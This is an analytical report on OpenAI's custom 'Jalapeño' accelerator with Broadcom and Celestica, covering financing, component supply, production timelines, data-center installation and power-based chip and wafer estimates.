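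Broadcom makes less profit per dollar of sales on custom accelerators than on its other products. In June, the company expected its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production) to fall to about 74%. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes the decline to the growing share of AI chips and the shrinking share of software. Accelerators probably have lower margins partly because their packages contain costly memory from another company. If Broadcom buys that memory and includes it in its price, revenue rises by the full cost of the memory but profit rises by much less.

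Selling complete racks would lower Broadcom's margin further, because more of the contents would come from other suppliers. Broadcom acknowledged this in December 2025 but expected total profit to keep growing, according to Statementdog's Chinese summary of the company's earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

A company's gross profit can rise while its margin falls. Suppose a company earns $16 billion of gross profit on $20 billion of sales, a margin of 80%. If it adds $10 billion of sales at a 50% margin, its gross profit rises to $21 billion and its overall margin falls to 70%. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Tan told analysts in September to "stop focusing on gross margin".

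OpenAI may want a second partner partly to negotiate a lower price from Broadcom. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that investors sold Broadcom's shares in September after OpenAI disclosed its chip work with Samsung. Ehsan asked whether Samsung had taken any of Broadcom's work. Samsung may only be supplying memory, which Broadcom does not make, or helping with a later chip. OpenAI cannot easily replace Broadcom on Jalapeño because Broadcom's engineers did the silicon implementation.

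### Borrowing to buy the systems

Broadcom is also helping its customers finance their purchases of its chips. In June 2026, it set up the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, and began with a $35 billion transaction for more than 1 gigawatt, according to Apollo (2026). Deutscher names Anthropic as the recipient.

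In October, Brady wrote in *The AI race may be decided by financing—not just better chips* (2026) that Broadcom had reportedly held talks to raise about $30 billion in debt to help OpenAI buy the chips the two companies are developing together. The talks may not lead to a loan, and the terms could change.

Anthropic's transaction works out at a little under $35 billion per gigawatt. On the same terms, $30 billion would finance at least 0.86 gigawatts, or about 5,400 Jalapeño systems at 160 kilowatts each. This is a rough comparison because Anthropic uses different chips and the debt may cover a different share of the total cost.

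At $35 billion per gigawatt, the full 10 gigawatts would cost $350 billion, which OpenAI could not pay from its current income. Brady cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than a figure that circulated among investors the month before. Lenders would care about that difference because OpenAI has to repay them from future revenue.

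The reported talks do not settle who would own the racks. If OpenAI borrowed the money itself, it would own them, and the lender would probably hold a claim on them as security. Alternatively, a separate company could borrow the money, buy the racks and lease them to OpenAI, which would then avoid a large upfront payment but owe rent for years.

In a larger deal reported in August, Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion for Anthropic and other unnamed companies. Deutscher thought these might include OpenAI. The debt could include $60 billion to $70 billion of senior notes and about $30 billion of junior notes. The borrower has to repay the senior notes first, so investors in the junior notes take more risk and normally receive more interest. Broadcom might also guarantee some of the debt.

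Suppose a $30 billion deal for OpenAI consisted of $20 billion of senior debt and $10 billion of junior debt. If OpenAI stopped paying and the lenders recovered only $16 billion, the junior lenders would lose everything and the senior lenders would be $4 billion short. If Broadcom had guaranteed the senior debt, it might have to cover that $4 billion, in effect returning some of the money it had earned from selling the chips.

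Jalapeño chips are harder to borrow against than Nvidia GPUs. A lender that repossesses Nvidia GPUs can sell or rent them to many companies whose engineers already know how to use them. Jalapeño can run other developers' models, but few programmers outside OpenAI know how to write software for it. Later generations of the chip will also reduce its value. These risks may be one reason lenders would want a guarantee from Broadcom.

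Competitors also help their customers pay. Brady reports that Nvidia has partnered with six finance firms to mobilize more than $500 billion for its customers' AI infrastructure. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta warrants, which give them the right to buy up to 320 million shares at a penny each. OpenAI therefore has to compare the financing as well as the chips, because an accelerator that costs less to make could still be a worse deal if the interest on the loan is higher.

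Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) points to Broadcom's customer concentration and increasingly complex financing. These risks are related because each loan Broadcom guarantees makes it more dependent on the few AI companies that buy most of its accelerators.

### The parts needed for one gigawatt

Even with funding, OpenAI has to compete for parts. At 160 kilowatts per system, one gigawatt can power 6,250 systems. The following estimates use the system's reported design and the illustrative yield of 45 usable compute dies per wafer.

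| Part | Per system | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño packages | 128 | 800,000 |
| N3P wafers for compute dies | 2.8 | 18,000 |
| CoWoS wafers, at 20 packages each | 6.4 | 40,000 |
| HBM4 stacks | 768 | 4.8 million |
| Ordinary memory in the host computers | 24 terabytes | 150,000 terabytes |
| Tomahawk 6 switch chips | 10 | 62,500 |
| Optical transceivers | 128 | 800,000 |
| Trays, each with at least one large circuit board | 40 | 250,000 |

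The CoWoS figure assumes interposers of about 2,000 square millimeters each. The table leaves out spares and parts that fail during assembly, so the real numbers would be higher.

### 3-nanometer wafers and packaging

OpenAI competes for N3P wafers with Nvidia, AMD and Apple, which has used the process for phone and laptop processors. It also competes for advanced wafers with Broadcom's other customers.

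In December 2025, Broadcom saw no obvious bottleneck in 2- or 3-nanometer capacity, according to Statementdog. It had $73 billion of AI orders, which it expected to deliver within 18 months. Orders have grown a lot since then, so Broadcom's assessment of capacity is weak evidence about supply in 2027.

A foundry cannot respond quickly to a shortage, because a new factory takes years to build. TSMC can convert some equipment from older processes, but then it makes fewer chips on those processes. A customer that has reserved capacity is therefore in a much better position than one that offers a higher price later.

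Packaging could run short even if there are enough N3P wafers. A gigawatt of Jalapeño systems would need more than twice as many CoWoS wafers as N3P wafers, because each interposer has to hold the memory as well as the compute die. An interposer wafer is much simpler to process than an N3P wafer, but the same lines also serve Nvidia, AMD and the other companies that put HBM in their accelerators.

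Jalapeño has an advantage here over chips with several compute dies, which need larger interposers. If a competing package covers 4,000 square millimeters, TSMC can fit only about seven on a wafer, compared with 20 for Jalapeño by the same approximation. But a larger package may also do more computing, so the number of packages per wafer doesn't fully measure what a customer gets.

The substrate under each finished module may also be scarce. CRN reported in September that Broadcom faced substrate shortages and expected a facility in Singapore to ease them somewhat in fiscal 2027. Statementdog had earlier described the plant as a way to strengthen Broadcom's own advanced packaging and secure its supply. Neither report links the plant to Jalapeño.

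A substrate costs far less than the silicon on top of it, but no package can ship without one. Large packages make the shortage worse because they need larger substrates, which take up more of the panel they are cut from and are more likely to have a defect.

### High-bandwidth and ordinary memory

The best public indication of OpenAI's HBM4 supply is the Korean report in March about Samsung. The maximum amount it gave would be enough for 0.58 gigawatts of Jalapeño systems, nearly six times OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts.

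Samsung was supposed to deliver this memory in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI planned to install only a limited number of systems. If the report was accurate, OpenAI may have been stockpiling memory for 2027. It may also have reserved more than it expected to take, or reduced the order later.

Stockpiling is reasonable when memory is scarce, but it ties up money, and OpenAI might be left with stacks it can't use if a later chip needs a different number or type. B0 probably uses the same memory as the first version, since OpenAI has not announced a change in memory capacity or bandwidth.

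Nvidia and AMD, Samsung's two larger HBM4 customers, can also buy from SK Hynix and Micron. OpenAI can too, in principle, but another maker's stacks have to pass tests with Jalapeño's memory controllers and packaging before OpenAI can use them in quantity. A second supplier would therefore help most if OpenAI began testing its stacks well before a shortage.

The host computers in each system need 24 terabytes of memory, compared with almost 30 for the accelerators. The hosts use ordinary memory, which is slower and easier to buy, but in July Celestica listed memory among its hard-to-find components and said it had supply agreements for it.

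Largely the same companies make HBM and ordinary memory. HBM takes up more wafer area per gigabyte, so a factory that switches to it produces fewer gigabytes. OpenAI's demand for accelerators can therefore make it harder to get ordinary memory for its own host computers.

### Circuit boards and optical parts

Celestica also has supply agreements for printed wiring boards, the bare boards to which it attaches components. Fewer suppliers can make these boards for AI servers and fast switches than for ordinary electronics.

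OpenAI competes for boards with some of Celestica's other customers. In July, Celestica had ten active programs for switches with 1.6-terabit ports and expected their production to surge in 2027. Production of AMD's Helios racks is due to rise in the first half of that year. The boards in these products differ from Jalapeño's in design but may need the same materials, board factories and test equipment.

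Celestica's size should help, because a board maker has good reason to look after a customer that plans to double its revenue. It also means Celestica may have to decide which of its own customers gets material first when a shipment is late. Contracts probably settle some of these questions in advance, but their terms are not public.

The optical transceivers that link racks need lasers, either built in or external. Broadcom has expanded production of several types of laser in 2026 and expects a significant further increase over the next two years, according to CRN. Futurum Research describes AI networking as a constraint on the growth of AI systems.

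A shortage of transceivers would be less damaging than a shortage of HBM4. A rack could still run many models over its internal copper links, but OpenAI could not spread one model or its stored conversations over several racks until the transceivers arrived.

### Taiwan and US tariffs

Both of Jalapeño's logic dies probably come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and TSMC does much of its CoWoS packaging there too. An earthquake, power failure, blockade or war could therefore stop production of the accelerators even if every other supplier were still working. Celestica could keep building servers only until it ran out of finished packages.

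Moving the chip to Samsung or Intel could easily delay it by more than a year, even with the existing RTL. Their transistors, wiring rules and basic circuits differ from TSMC's, so Broadcom would have to repeat the physical design and OpenAI would need new masks.

TSMC has planned 3-nanometer production in Arizona for 2027, which may eventually reduce this dependence. OpenAI and Broadcom would still have to check chips from the new factory before using them in quantity. If TSMC then sent the wafers to Taiwan for packaging, a disruption there could still interrupt the supply of finished chips.

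Rack assembly is easier to relocate because Celestica has factories in several countries. A plant in Texas could assemble the racks, but it would still need accelerators from Asia. The move would mainly shorten the final delivery to American data centers and perhaps change which tariffs applied.

In January 2026, the US government imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. It exempted chips for use in US data centers and said that broader semiconductor tariffs might follow. Under those terms, OpenAI would not have to pay the tariff on Jalapeño chips for its American sites, though a later change could remove the exemption. In October 2025, Celestica had warned investors that it could not reliably predict changes in trade policy and that its forecast assumed no material changes.

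Consignment would not reduce such a tariff. When a buyer gives a foreign manufacturer free parts, US customs rules generally include their value in the price of the imported product. In the invented example, a 25% tariff on $4 million of accelerators would be $1 million per system, more than the $800,000 Celestica would receive for its own parts and work.

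## When volume production starts

Broadcom expected Jalapeño to go into production in late 2026. Celestica plans mass production for 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of that year. Broadcom supplies chips and Celestica builds racks, so these dates conflict less than they seem to. TSMC can be making chips for months before the racks that contain them are in use.

### What counts as production

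News reports about a new chip often use "production" for almost anything that happens after the design is finished. For Jalapeño, it helps to separate seven milestones:

| Milestone | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tape-out | The designers release the finished layout to TSMC |
| Engineering samples | TSMC makes the first working chips and OpenAI tests them |
| Start of chip production | TSMC begins making a settled version of the chip for use in data centers |
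| First rack deliveries | Celestica ships complete systems to OpenAI or its partners |
| First customer request | An installed system answers a real user's prompt |
| Volume production | A factory turns out chips or racks in quantity, week after week |
| Gigawatt-scale deployment | Installed systems draw about a gigawatt, which takes about 6,250 of them |

These milestones can happen in a different order. Celestica can fill the first racks with engineering samples, so a delivered rack does not prove that TSMC has started volume production. OpenAI could also serve its first customer request from a single system, long before it has enough systems to make a difference to ChatGPT's users.

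Volume production is the vaguest of these terms because no particular number marks its start. It also starts twice, first for the chips and later for the racks.

A first deployment can be far smaller than a gigawatt. Chip factories usually move wafers in batches of up to 25. At the illustrative yield of 45 usable dies per wafer, a full batch would provide 1,125 compute dies, enough for eight systems with about 100 dies to spare. Those systems would draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of Broadcom's 2027 target of 1.3 gigawatts.

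### Who promised production in late 2026

The phrase seems to come from Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive. On June 3, 2026, three weeks before the launch, he told investors that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and was "on track for production late 2026", according to MarketBeat's transcript of the call. There is no clear public example of similar wording before then.

Tan was almost certainly talking about the chip, and he did not say "volume production". Later in the call, an analyst asked whether the choice between selling racks and selling chips had been settled. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan replied, and his chief financial officer added that Broadcom was only in the chip business.

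This was a change from October 2025, when the companies announced that Broadcom would deploy racks. It strengthens the case that OpenAI buys its racks from Celestica. It also means we can't tell from Tan's date when complete systems will be ready.

Even for a chip, "production" could mean that TSMC starts the first production wafers or that Broadcom ships the first finished chips, at least four months later. To ship production chips by December, Broadcom would have needed wafers in the factory by about August, when OpenAI had not yet tested B0.

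Tan's forecast is easier to meet if he meant the start of production wafers. The schedule would still be tight if OpenAI waited for B0's test results.

In Broadcom's next update, on September 2, Tan said that the company had shipped Jalapeño during its fiscal third quarter and would continue to do so in the fourth, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), an English and Chinese transcript of the call. The third quarter ended on August 2 (INDmoney, 2026), so the first shipments took place by then.

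These were probably engineering samples. On August 25, Shan and colleagues wrote that it would be "some time" before OpenAI had anything more than samples. Tan's wording also hints at this. He said Broadcom had begun "production shipments" of a new Google chip and expected production shipments of Meta's chip in the next quarter, but for Jalapeño he spoke only of shipments. He may not have chosen his words that carefully on an earnings call.

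### The other forecasts

According to a September 2025 report, the chip's schedule had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Broadcom met the later date if it was for the first shipments of working chips, but if it was for mass production, the schedule has slipped again by at least one quarter.

A month after that report, OpenAI and Broadcom set a target of starting to deploy racks in the second half of 2026. At the June launch, OpenAI narrowed this to "initial deployment by the end of 2026". Tan's quotation in the same announcement, which mentions gigawatt-scale data centers "beginning in 2026", is consistent with a small start, because a data center that will eventually use a gigawatt can begin with a few racks. According to Axios, OpenAI was already telling reporters that it planned to use the chips for customer queries before the end of 2026 and that large volumes would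 come in 2027.

Celestica's July forecast is the most useful for the racks because it gives separate dates for deliveries and mass production. Celestica expected to begin delivering racks to OpenAI late in 2026 and planned mass production for 2027. In response to an analyst's question, the company described the 2026 racks as samples and said that production would continue to rise "well into 2028".

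In August, OpenAI repeated its target of putting Jalapeño into its own infrastructure by the end of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Unnamed sources, to Reuters | First chip in 2026 | Chips |
| September 2025 | Press report | Slip from second to third quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
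| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom | Deployment starts in second half of 2026 and ends by late 2029 | Racks |
| June 3, 2026 | Broadcom, in MarketBeat | Production in late 2026; 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 | Chips |
| June 24, 2026 | OpenAI | First deployment by end of 2026 | Systems in data centers |
| June 24, 2026 | OpenAI, in Axios | Real volume in 2027 | Chips |
| July 28, 2026 | Celestica | First deliveries late in 2026; mass production in 2027 | Racks |
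| August 25, 2026 | Shan and colleagues | Gradual rise through 2027, with most output at the end of the year | Chips |
| September 2, 2026 | Broadcom, in StatementDog | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027; over 5 gigawatts in 2028, including the next chip | Chips, probably |

None of the forecasts from June 2026 onward promises large numbers of finished racks in 2026.

### Why racks come months after chips

Suppose TSMC starts the first production wafers on November 1, 2026. The companies have not published how long the steps after fabrication take, so those durations are rough assumptions.

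| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating the wafers | 3 to 4 months | Early February to early March 2027 |
| Packaging and final test | 1 to 2 months | Early March to early May |
| Building and testing trays and racks | 1 to 1½ months | Early April to mid-June |
| Shipping, installation and local tests | ½ to 1½ months | Mid-April to late July |

Broadcom could accurately say that the chip was in production in late 2026, and Celestica that mass production of the racks would begin in 2027. OpenAI's plan for a first deployment in 2026 also fits these dates, provided the first racks use chips made before production started.

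Celestica's other new products suggest a similar gap between samples and volume production. In July, it told investors that it would ship samples of its switch for AMD's Helios racks toward the end of 2026 and that production would increase substantially in the first half of 2027. It expected samples of another switch, with optical parts built in beside the switch chip, in the first half of 2027 and mass production in the second half. In both cases, the gap is about six months or less. If OpenAI's racks follow the same pattern, mass production would start by about the middle of 2027.

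It could start sooner, but Celestica has good reason to wait for the reliability data that OpenAI plans to collect through January 2027.

Nvidia moved faster with Rubin. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia finished the tape-out of Rubin's package in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño's, and Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026. At that pace, Jalapeño systems would have started shipping in September. But Nvidia has done this many times, while OpenAI was building its first chip and its first rack together.

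### Whether 1.3 gigawatts can be running in 2027

In June, Tan described the 1.3 gigawatts as a "contractual commitment" under the larger 10-gigawatt agreement. This is firmer than the term sheet the companies had signed for the racks in October 2025. In September, he said that Jalapeño was on track for this amount. At 160 kilowatts per system, it would take:

- 1,300,000 ÷ 160 = 8,125 systems
- 8,125 × 128 = 1.04 million chips
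- 1.04 million ÷ 52 = 20,000 chips per week, on average

Twenty thousand chips per week would fill about 156 systems. If output started at zero in January and grew by the same amount every week, it would have to reach about 40,000 chips per week by December to average 20,000.

If a finished chip takes three months to reach a working rack, chips finished after September will not be running by the end of the year. The later in the year TSMC makes the chips, the more of them will miss that date. The following table assumes that TSMC finishes all 1.04 million chips during 2027.

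| Pattern of chip output in 2027 | Share finished in the last three months | Running by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The same every week | 25% | 0.98 gigawatts |
| Steady rise from zero | 44% | 0.73 gigawatts |
| Accelerating rise (output grows with the square of time) | 58% | 0.55 gigawatts |

Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come at the end of the year, which most closely matches the accelerating rise. In that case, less than half of the 1.3 gigawatts would be running by the end of 2027, even if Broadcom delivered every chip on time.

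Tan said "deploy", which normally means installed equipment. But a company that sells only chips may count a gigawatt as deployed once it has shipped enough chips to supply it. If so, Broadcom could meet its commitment in December 2027 even if OpenAI doesn't finish installing the systems until the following spring.

Tan also did not say whether he meant calendar 2027 or Broadcom's fiscal 2027. The fiscal year ends around the start of November, which would leave two months less to reach the same total.

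Celestica's forecasts are compatible with 8,125 systems but don't confirm that number. At $800,000 per system, Celestica would receive $6.5 billion, which is near the most that "several billion" could reasonably mean. A lower price per system would also fit. The memory that Samsung reportedly set aside for 2026 would cover less than half of what the 1.3 gigawatts require, so OpenAI needs another large supply for 2027.

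Tan told investors that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2028, which is weaker than a contractual commitment. The figure includes Jalapeño's successor. Together with the 1.3 gigawatts, it would bring the total to about 6.3 gigawatts, so OpenAI would need another 3.7 in 2029 to reach 10 on time.

Delays to Jalapeño matter more because its successor is already in development. The successor was approaching tape-out in September, and Broadcom and OpenAI were also developing a third generation. If the successor taped out by the end of 2026 and then took as long as Jalapeño to reach mass production, it would be ready during 2028. Jalapeño might then have only about a year as OpenAI's newest chip. If Jalapeño's production slipped by six months, OpenAI would have to decide whether to keep buying it or save its power and money for the successor.

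### Where the plan stood in early December 2026

On its next earnings call, on October 27, Celestica said it expected revenue to grow from quarter to quarter in 2027 and to be higher in the second half than in the first as large programs ramp up (Kearing, 2026, *What Celestica (CLS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). This forecast covers all of Celestica's business, but it fits a plan for OpenAI's racks to arrive in quantity around the middle of the year or later.

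The size of the increase can be estimated. Celestica expected about $6.4 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If revenue grew at a constant rate, it would have to rise by about 18.5% every quarter:

| Quarter of 2027 | Revenue at constant growth |
|---|---|
| First | $7.6 billion |
| Second | $9.0 billion |
| Third | $10.7 billion |
| Fourth | $12.7 billion |

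Celestica would earn about 58% of the year's revenue in the second half, and its factories would do twice as much business in late 2027 as a year earlier. It would have to start producing OpenAI's racks while also increasing its output of several other products.

Celestica is already stocking up. Kearing reports that Celestica's inventory rose by $1.1 billion in the third quarter, to $4.5 billion, and that the company lowered its 2026 free cash flow forecast from $600 million to $460 million because of spending to prepare for 2027. Some of this inventory may be for Jalapeño racks, but it would not include the accelerators if OpenAI supplies them on consignment.

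Celestica's third-quarter results do not show whether it had begun delivering racks. Its revenue from computing and storage equipment rose 242%, but it attributed this to storage and to AI computers for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Celestica does not count OpenAI as a hyperscaler, but as a "digital native" customer. Revenue from a few sample racks would also be too small to notice in a quarterly total of $5.83 billion.

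As of December 5, there appears to be no public report that Celestica has delivered a Jalapeño rack or that the chip has processed a customer's request. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the deadline is December 31 and neither company has to announce that a few samples have arrived. OpenAI could also send some of ChatGPT's traffic to Jalapeño without users being able to tell.

| Part of the plan | Target | Status on December 5, 2026 |
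|---|---|---|
| Working samples at production speed and power | No public date | Met by June 2026 |
| First chip shipments from Broadcom | Third quarter of 2026, if the 2025 report meant this | Met by August 2 |
| Start of chip production | Late 2026 | Unknown |
| First rack deliveries | Late 2026 | Unknown |
| First customer request | End of 2026 | Unknown |
| Volume production of chips | 2027 | Not yet due |
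| Mass production of racks | 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1.3 gigawatts | 2027 | Not yet due |

"Volume production in late 2026" will not happen if it means large numbers of complete systems, which Celestica ruled out in July. Large numbers of finished chips are also very unlikely by then, because OpenAI still had only samples in late August and a production wafer takes months to become a packaged chip. TSMC could still plausibly start small-scale production in that period.

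OpenAI's own target is much easier to meet. It plans to have a limited number of systems in place by the end of the year, and A0 chips that already run its models would be good enough for this first deployment. Nothing published since August contradicts that plan.

Broadcom may soon resolve some of the uncertainty, since it usually reports its fiscal fourth quarter in December. If Tan reports production shipments of Jalapeño for the quarter that ended around November 1, TSMC must have started those wafers by the summer, and the first racks probably contain A0 chips. If he says production is only beginning, racks with production chips are unlikely to be running before spring 2027.

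## What it takes to install the racks in data centers

When a Jalapeño system reaches a data center, technicians must connect it to power, cooling and the network before it can run a model. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is trying to shorten this "dock-to-rack" time. OpenAI and its partners have not published installation instructions, so the steps below follow common practice for dense AI racks, with Jalapeño figures where available.

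### From the loading dock to the first prompt

The floor has to bear the racks' weight. A 1.5-tonne accelerator rack with a base of 0.6 by 1.2 meters puts a load of about 2,100 kilograms per square meter on the floor. Many older data centers have raised floors designed for about 1,200. A host can reinforce such a floor, spread the load with a steel frame or stand the racks on a concrete slab. Ramps and elevators from the loading dock also have to be strong enough.

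The host also has to prepare the electrical supply and should reserve up to 180 kilowatts per system. At 415 volts, a common three-phase supply for server racks, the accelerator rack alone would draw about 180 amps on each phase. Many operators run two separate feeds to each rack, each able to carry the full load, in case one fails. During a power cut, batteries supply power until the backup generators start.

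Connecting the site to the grid can take much longer than building the racks. Some operators avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026) advises developers of Texas sites to forecast realistically how electricity demand will grow in phases, and to treat the utility's milestones as conditions for investing. A phased forecast would suit Jalapeño because OpenAI will receive few racks at first.

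If each accelerator rack needs 2.1 liters of cooling water per second, a site with 625 systems has to pump about 1,300 liters per second through them. The heat then has to leave the building, and removing 100 megawatts entirely by evaporation would use about 3.6 million liters of water per day. A closed loop with fans uses far less water but more electricity, which OpenAI is also short of. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the company's Georgia data center project has a closed-loop system.

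Next, technicians probably have to reconnect the 128 PCIe cables between the two racks of each system, which would take more than four hours of work at two minutes per cable. Each of the 16 host trays also has two 200-gigabit links to the data center's network, or 32 per system. Finally, optical fibers join the accelerator racks in groups of up to 16. A site with 625 systems would have 39 full groups and one system left over.

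An acceptance test then determines whether the customer takes over the equipment or the supplier has to repair it. Technicians repeat the factory's leak, link and full-load tests. They also have to test the building with many systems running at once, which Celestica can't do in its factory. If hundreds of systems start a heavy job together, the site's power draw can jump by tens of megawatts almost instantly, so operators usually increase the load in stages.

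OpenAI's software goes on last, including its internal serving engine, Teacup. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, and a single host tray could receive them in about 10 seconds at its full network speed. OpenAI would then normally compare the new system's answers with those of a system it already trusts. In the lab, Shan and colleagues confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia chips on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

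### Who hosts the racks

Microsoft is the only host the companies named at the launch. The month before, The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* reported that Broadcom would finance the first phase of production, at a cost of about $18 billion, only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips* puts that phase at 1.3 gigawatts, so Microsoft's share would be about 520 megawatts, or 3,250 systems.

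Microsoft would install the chips in its own data centers and rent them back to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Broadcom would then have a customer with excellent credit, but OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft to use chips it designed itself. In an internal message, OpenAI manager Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive".

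Microsoft had not agreed at that point. Neither company appears to have announced a purchase since, and the reported October talks about $30 billion of debt suggest that the financing was still unsettled. Microsoft is still a plausible host because it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner under an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April.

The first specific site reported is in Texas. On December 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data center it would lease from SB Energy, a developer SoftBank controls. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the 1.2-gigawatt site is near Austin and that buildings of about 300 and 450 megawatts are planned there. Reuters carried the report but could not immediately verify it.

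This is probably the site in Milam County, northeast of Austin, where SB Energy was already developing a data center for OpenAI. OpenAI says the two companies designed it to minimize water use and plan to build new power generation for it. pv magazine USA (2026) describes that generation as solar power with storage.

OpenAI can't put Jalapeño in every building it leases. SB Energy is also building a much larger campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, where Nvidia will be the exclusive provider of AI computing equipment, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). This excludes Jalapeño from 8 gigawatts of OpenAI's future capacity. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's lease at the campus.

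| Host | Reported arrangement | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Buys about 40% of the first chips, installs them and rents them to OpenAI | Named at the launch; no purchase announced |
| SB Energy, in Texas | Builds a data center and leases it to OpenAI for about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño | In talks |
| Neoclouds | Work with OpenAI on deployment | Reported in August, without names |

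Friar's August list of OpenAI's computing partners includes one well-known neocloud, CoreWeave, but does not connect it to Jalapeño. More hosts may follow. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) cites one person familiar with the SB Energy talks as saying that other projects were also under discussion.

### From a gigawatt back to wafers

The power available at a site sets an upper limit on the number of chips it can run, and from that one can estimate how many wafers TSMC has to process. At 160 kilowatts per system, one gigawatt of equipment power is enough for 6,250 systems, or 800,000 chips. Making that many chips would take:

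- 800,000 chips ÷ 60 dies per wafer = 13,334 wafers, if every die works
- 800,000 chips ÷ 42 usable dies per wafer = about 19,000 wafers, if 70% work

The 70% figure is an assumption, slightly more cautious than the 45 usable dies per wafer in the earlier yield example. The calculation also assumes one compute die per chip, no spares and no losses after the wafer test. If 8% of packages failed during assembly and OpenAI bought 2% extra as spares, the total would rise from 19,000 to about 21,100 wafers.

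The same method gives the requirements for OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts and for the proposed Texas deployment:

| Equipment power | Systems | Chips | Wafers if every die works | Wafers if 70% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 625 | 80,000 | 1,334 | 1,905 |
| 300 megawatts | 1,875 | 240,000 | 4,000 | 5,715 |
| 1 gigawatt | 6,250 | 800,000 | 13,334 | 19,048 |

Broadcom's 2027 commitment requires an average of 20,000 chips per week, so 100 megawatts of chips is only four weeks of output. Installing them would still be difficult, because the hosts would have to bring about 24 systems into service every week to finish in six months.

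These figures change if the stated power also has to run the cooling. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. OpenAI's Ohio campus will have 10 gigawatts of power for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). That is a ratio of 1.25, although some of the extra power may be a reserve.

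| What one gigawatt has to cover | Systems | Chips | Wafers if 70% of dies work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment at 141 kilowatts per system, with chips at 550 watts | 7,100 | 908,000 | 21,600 |
| Equipment at 160 kilowatts per system | 6,250 | 800,000 | 19,000 |
| Equipment at the 180 kilowatts a cautious host would reserve | 5,600 | 711,000 | 16,900 |
| Equipment at 160 kilowatts, plus 10% for cooling and losses | 5,700 | 727,000 | 17,300 |
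| Equipment at 160 kilowatts, plus 25% for cooling and losses | 5,000 | 640,000 | 15,200 |

A "gigawatt of Jalapeño" could mean 640,000 to 908,000 chips. It is also unclear from reports about the Texas site whether its 300 megawatts includes cooling. If it does, and the ratio is the same as in Ohio, the building can power 1,500 systems instead of 1,875.

### Why OpenAI designs for output per watt

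Once a site is using all its available power, OpenAI can serve more users there only by getting more tokens from the same energy. Engineers often measure this in tokens per second per megawatt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is equivalent to tokens per joule.

In the August benchmarks, Jalapeño's peak on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B was 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with 44,960 for Nvidia's GB200. That is about 85 tokens per joule, apparently counting the tokens in the prompt as well as the reply. However, OpenAI divided by the chips' rated power alone, and a data center also has to power everything around them:

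- Chips alone: 85 tokens per joule
- Whole system, where the chips' rated power is 56% of the total: 48 tokens per joule
- Whole site, with 25% more for cooling and losses: 38 tokens per joule

Nvidia's systems have such overheads too, so Jalapeño could still keep much of its lead. But a host that used the first figure to plan a site would expect the site to do more than twice as much work as it could.

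According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI argued at Hot Chips that idle accelerators still draw baseline power. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators, each tuned for its phase. When users send longer prompts or ask for longer replies, one group becomes overloaded while the other sits idle. To avoid this, Jalapeño handles both phases and switches off the parts of the chip that the current phase doesn't need.

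This also makes the hosts' work easier, because all the racks are alike and can share spare parts. Shan and colleagues think separate groups can still be better where demand is large, stable and predictable, but OpenAI expects its mix of work to keep changing.

### Reliability data and spare parts

OpenAI is collecting reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027. Before filling a building with racks, a data center operator needs to know how often parts fail over months of ordinary use. Benchmark runs don't show this because they are short and engineers are on hand to fix problems.

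Even a low failure rate causes frequent interruptions in a large system. OpenAI has not published a failure rate for the chip, but if 2% failed each year, a system of 128 chips would have a failure about every five months, and a linked group of 2,048 would have one about every nine days. If a model runs across the whole group, the software has to detect the failure and move the work before users notice. Shan and colleagues list monitoring and resilience among the remaining problems.

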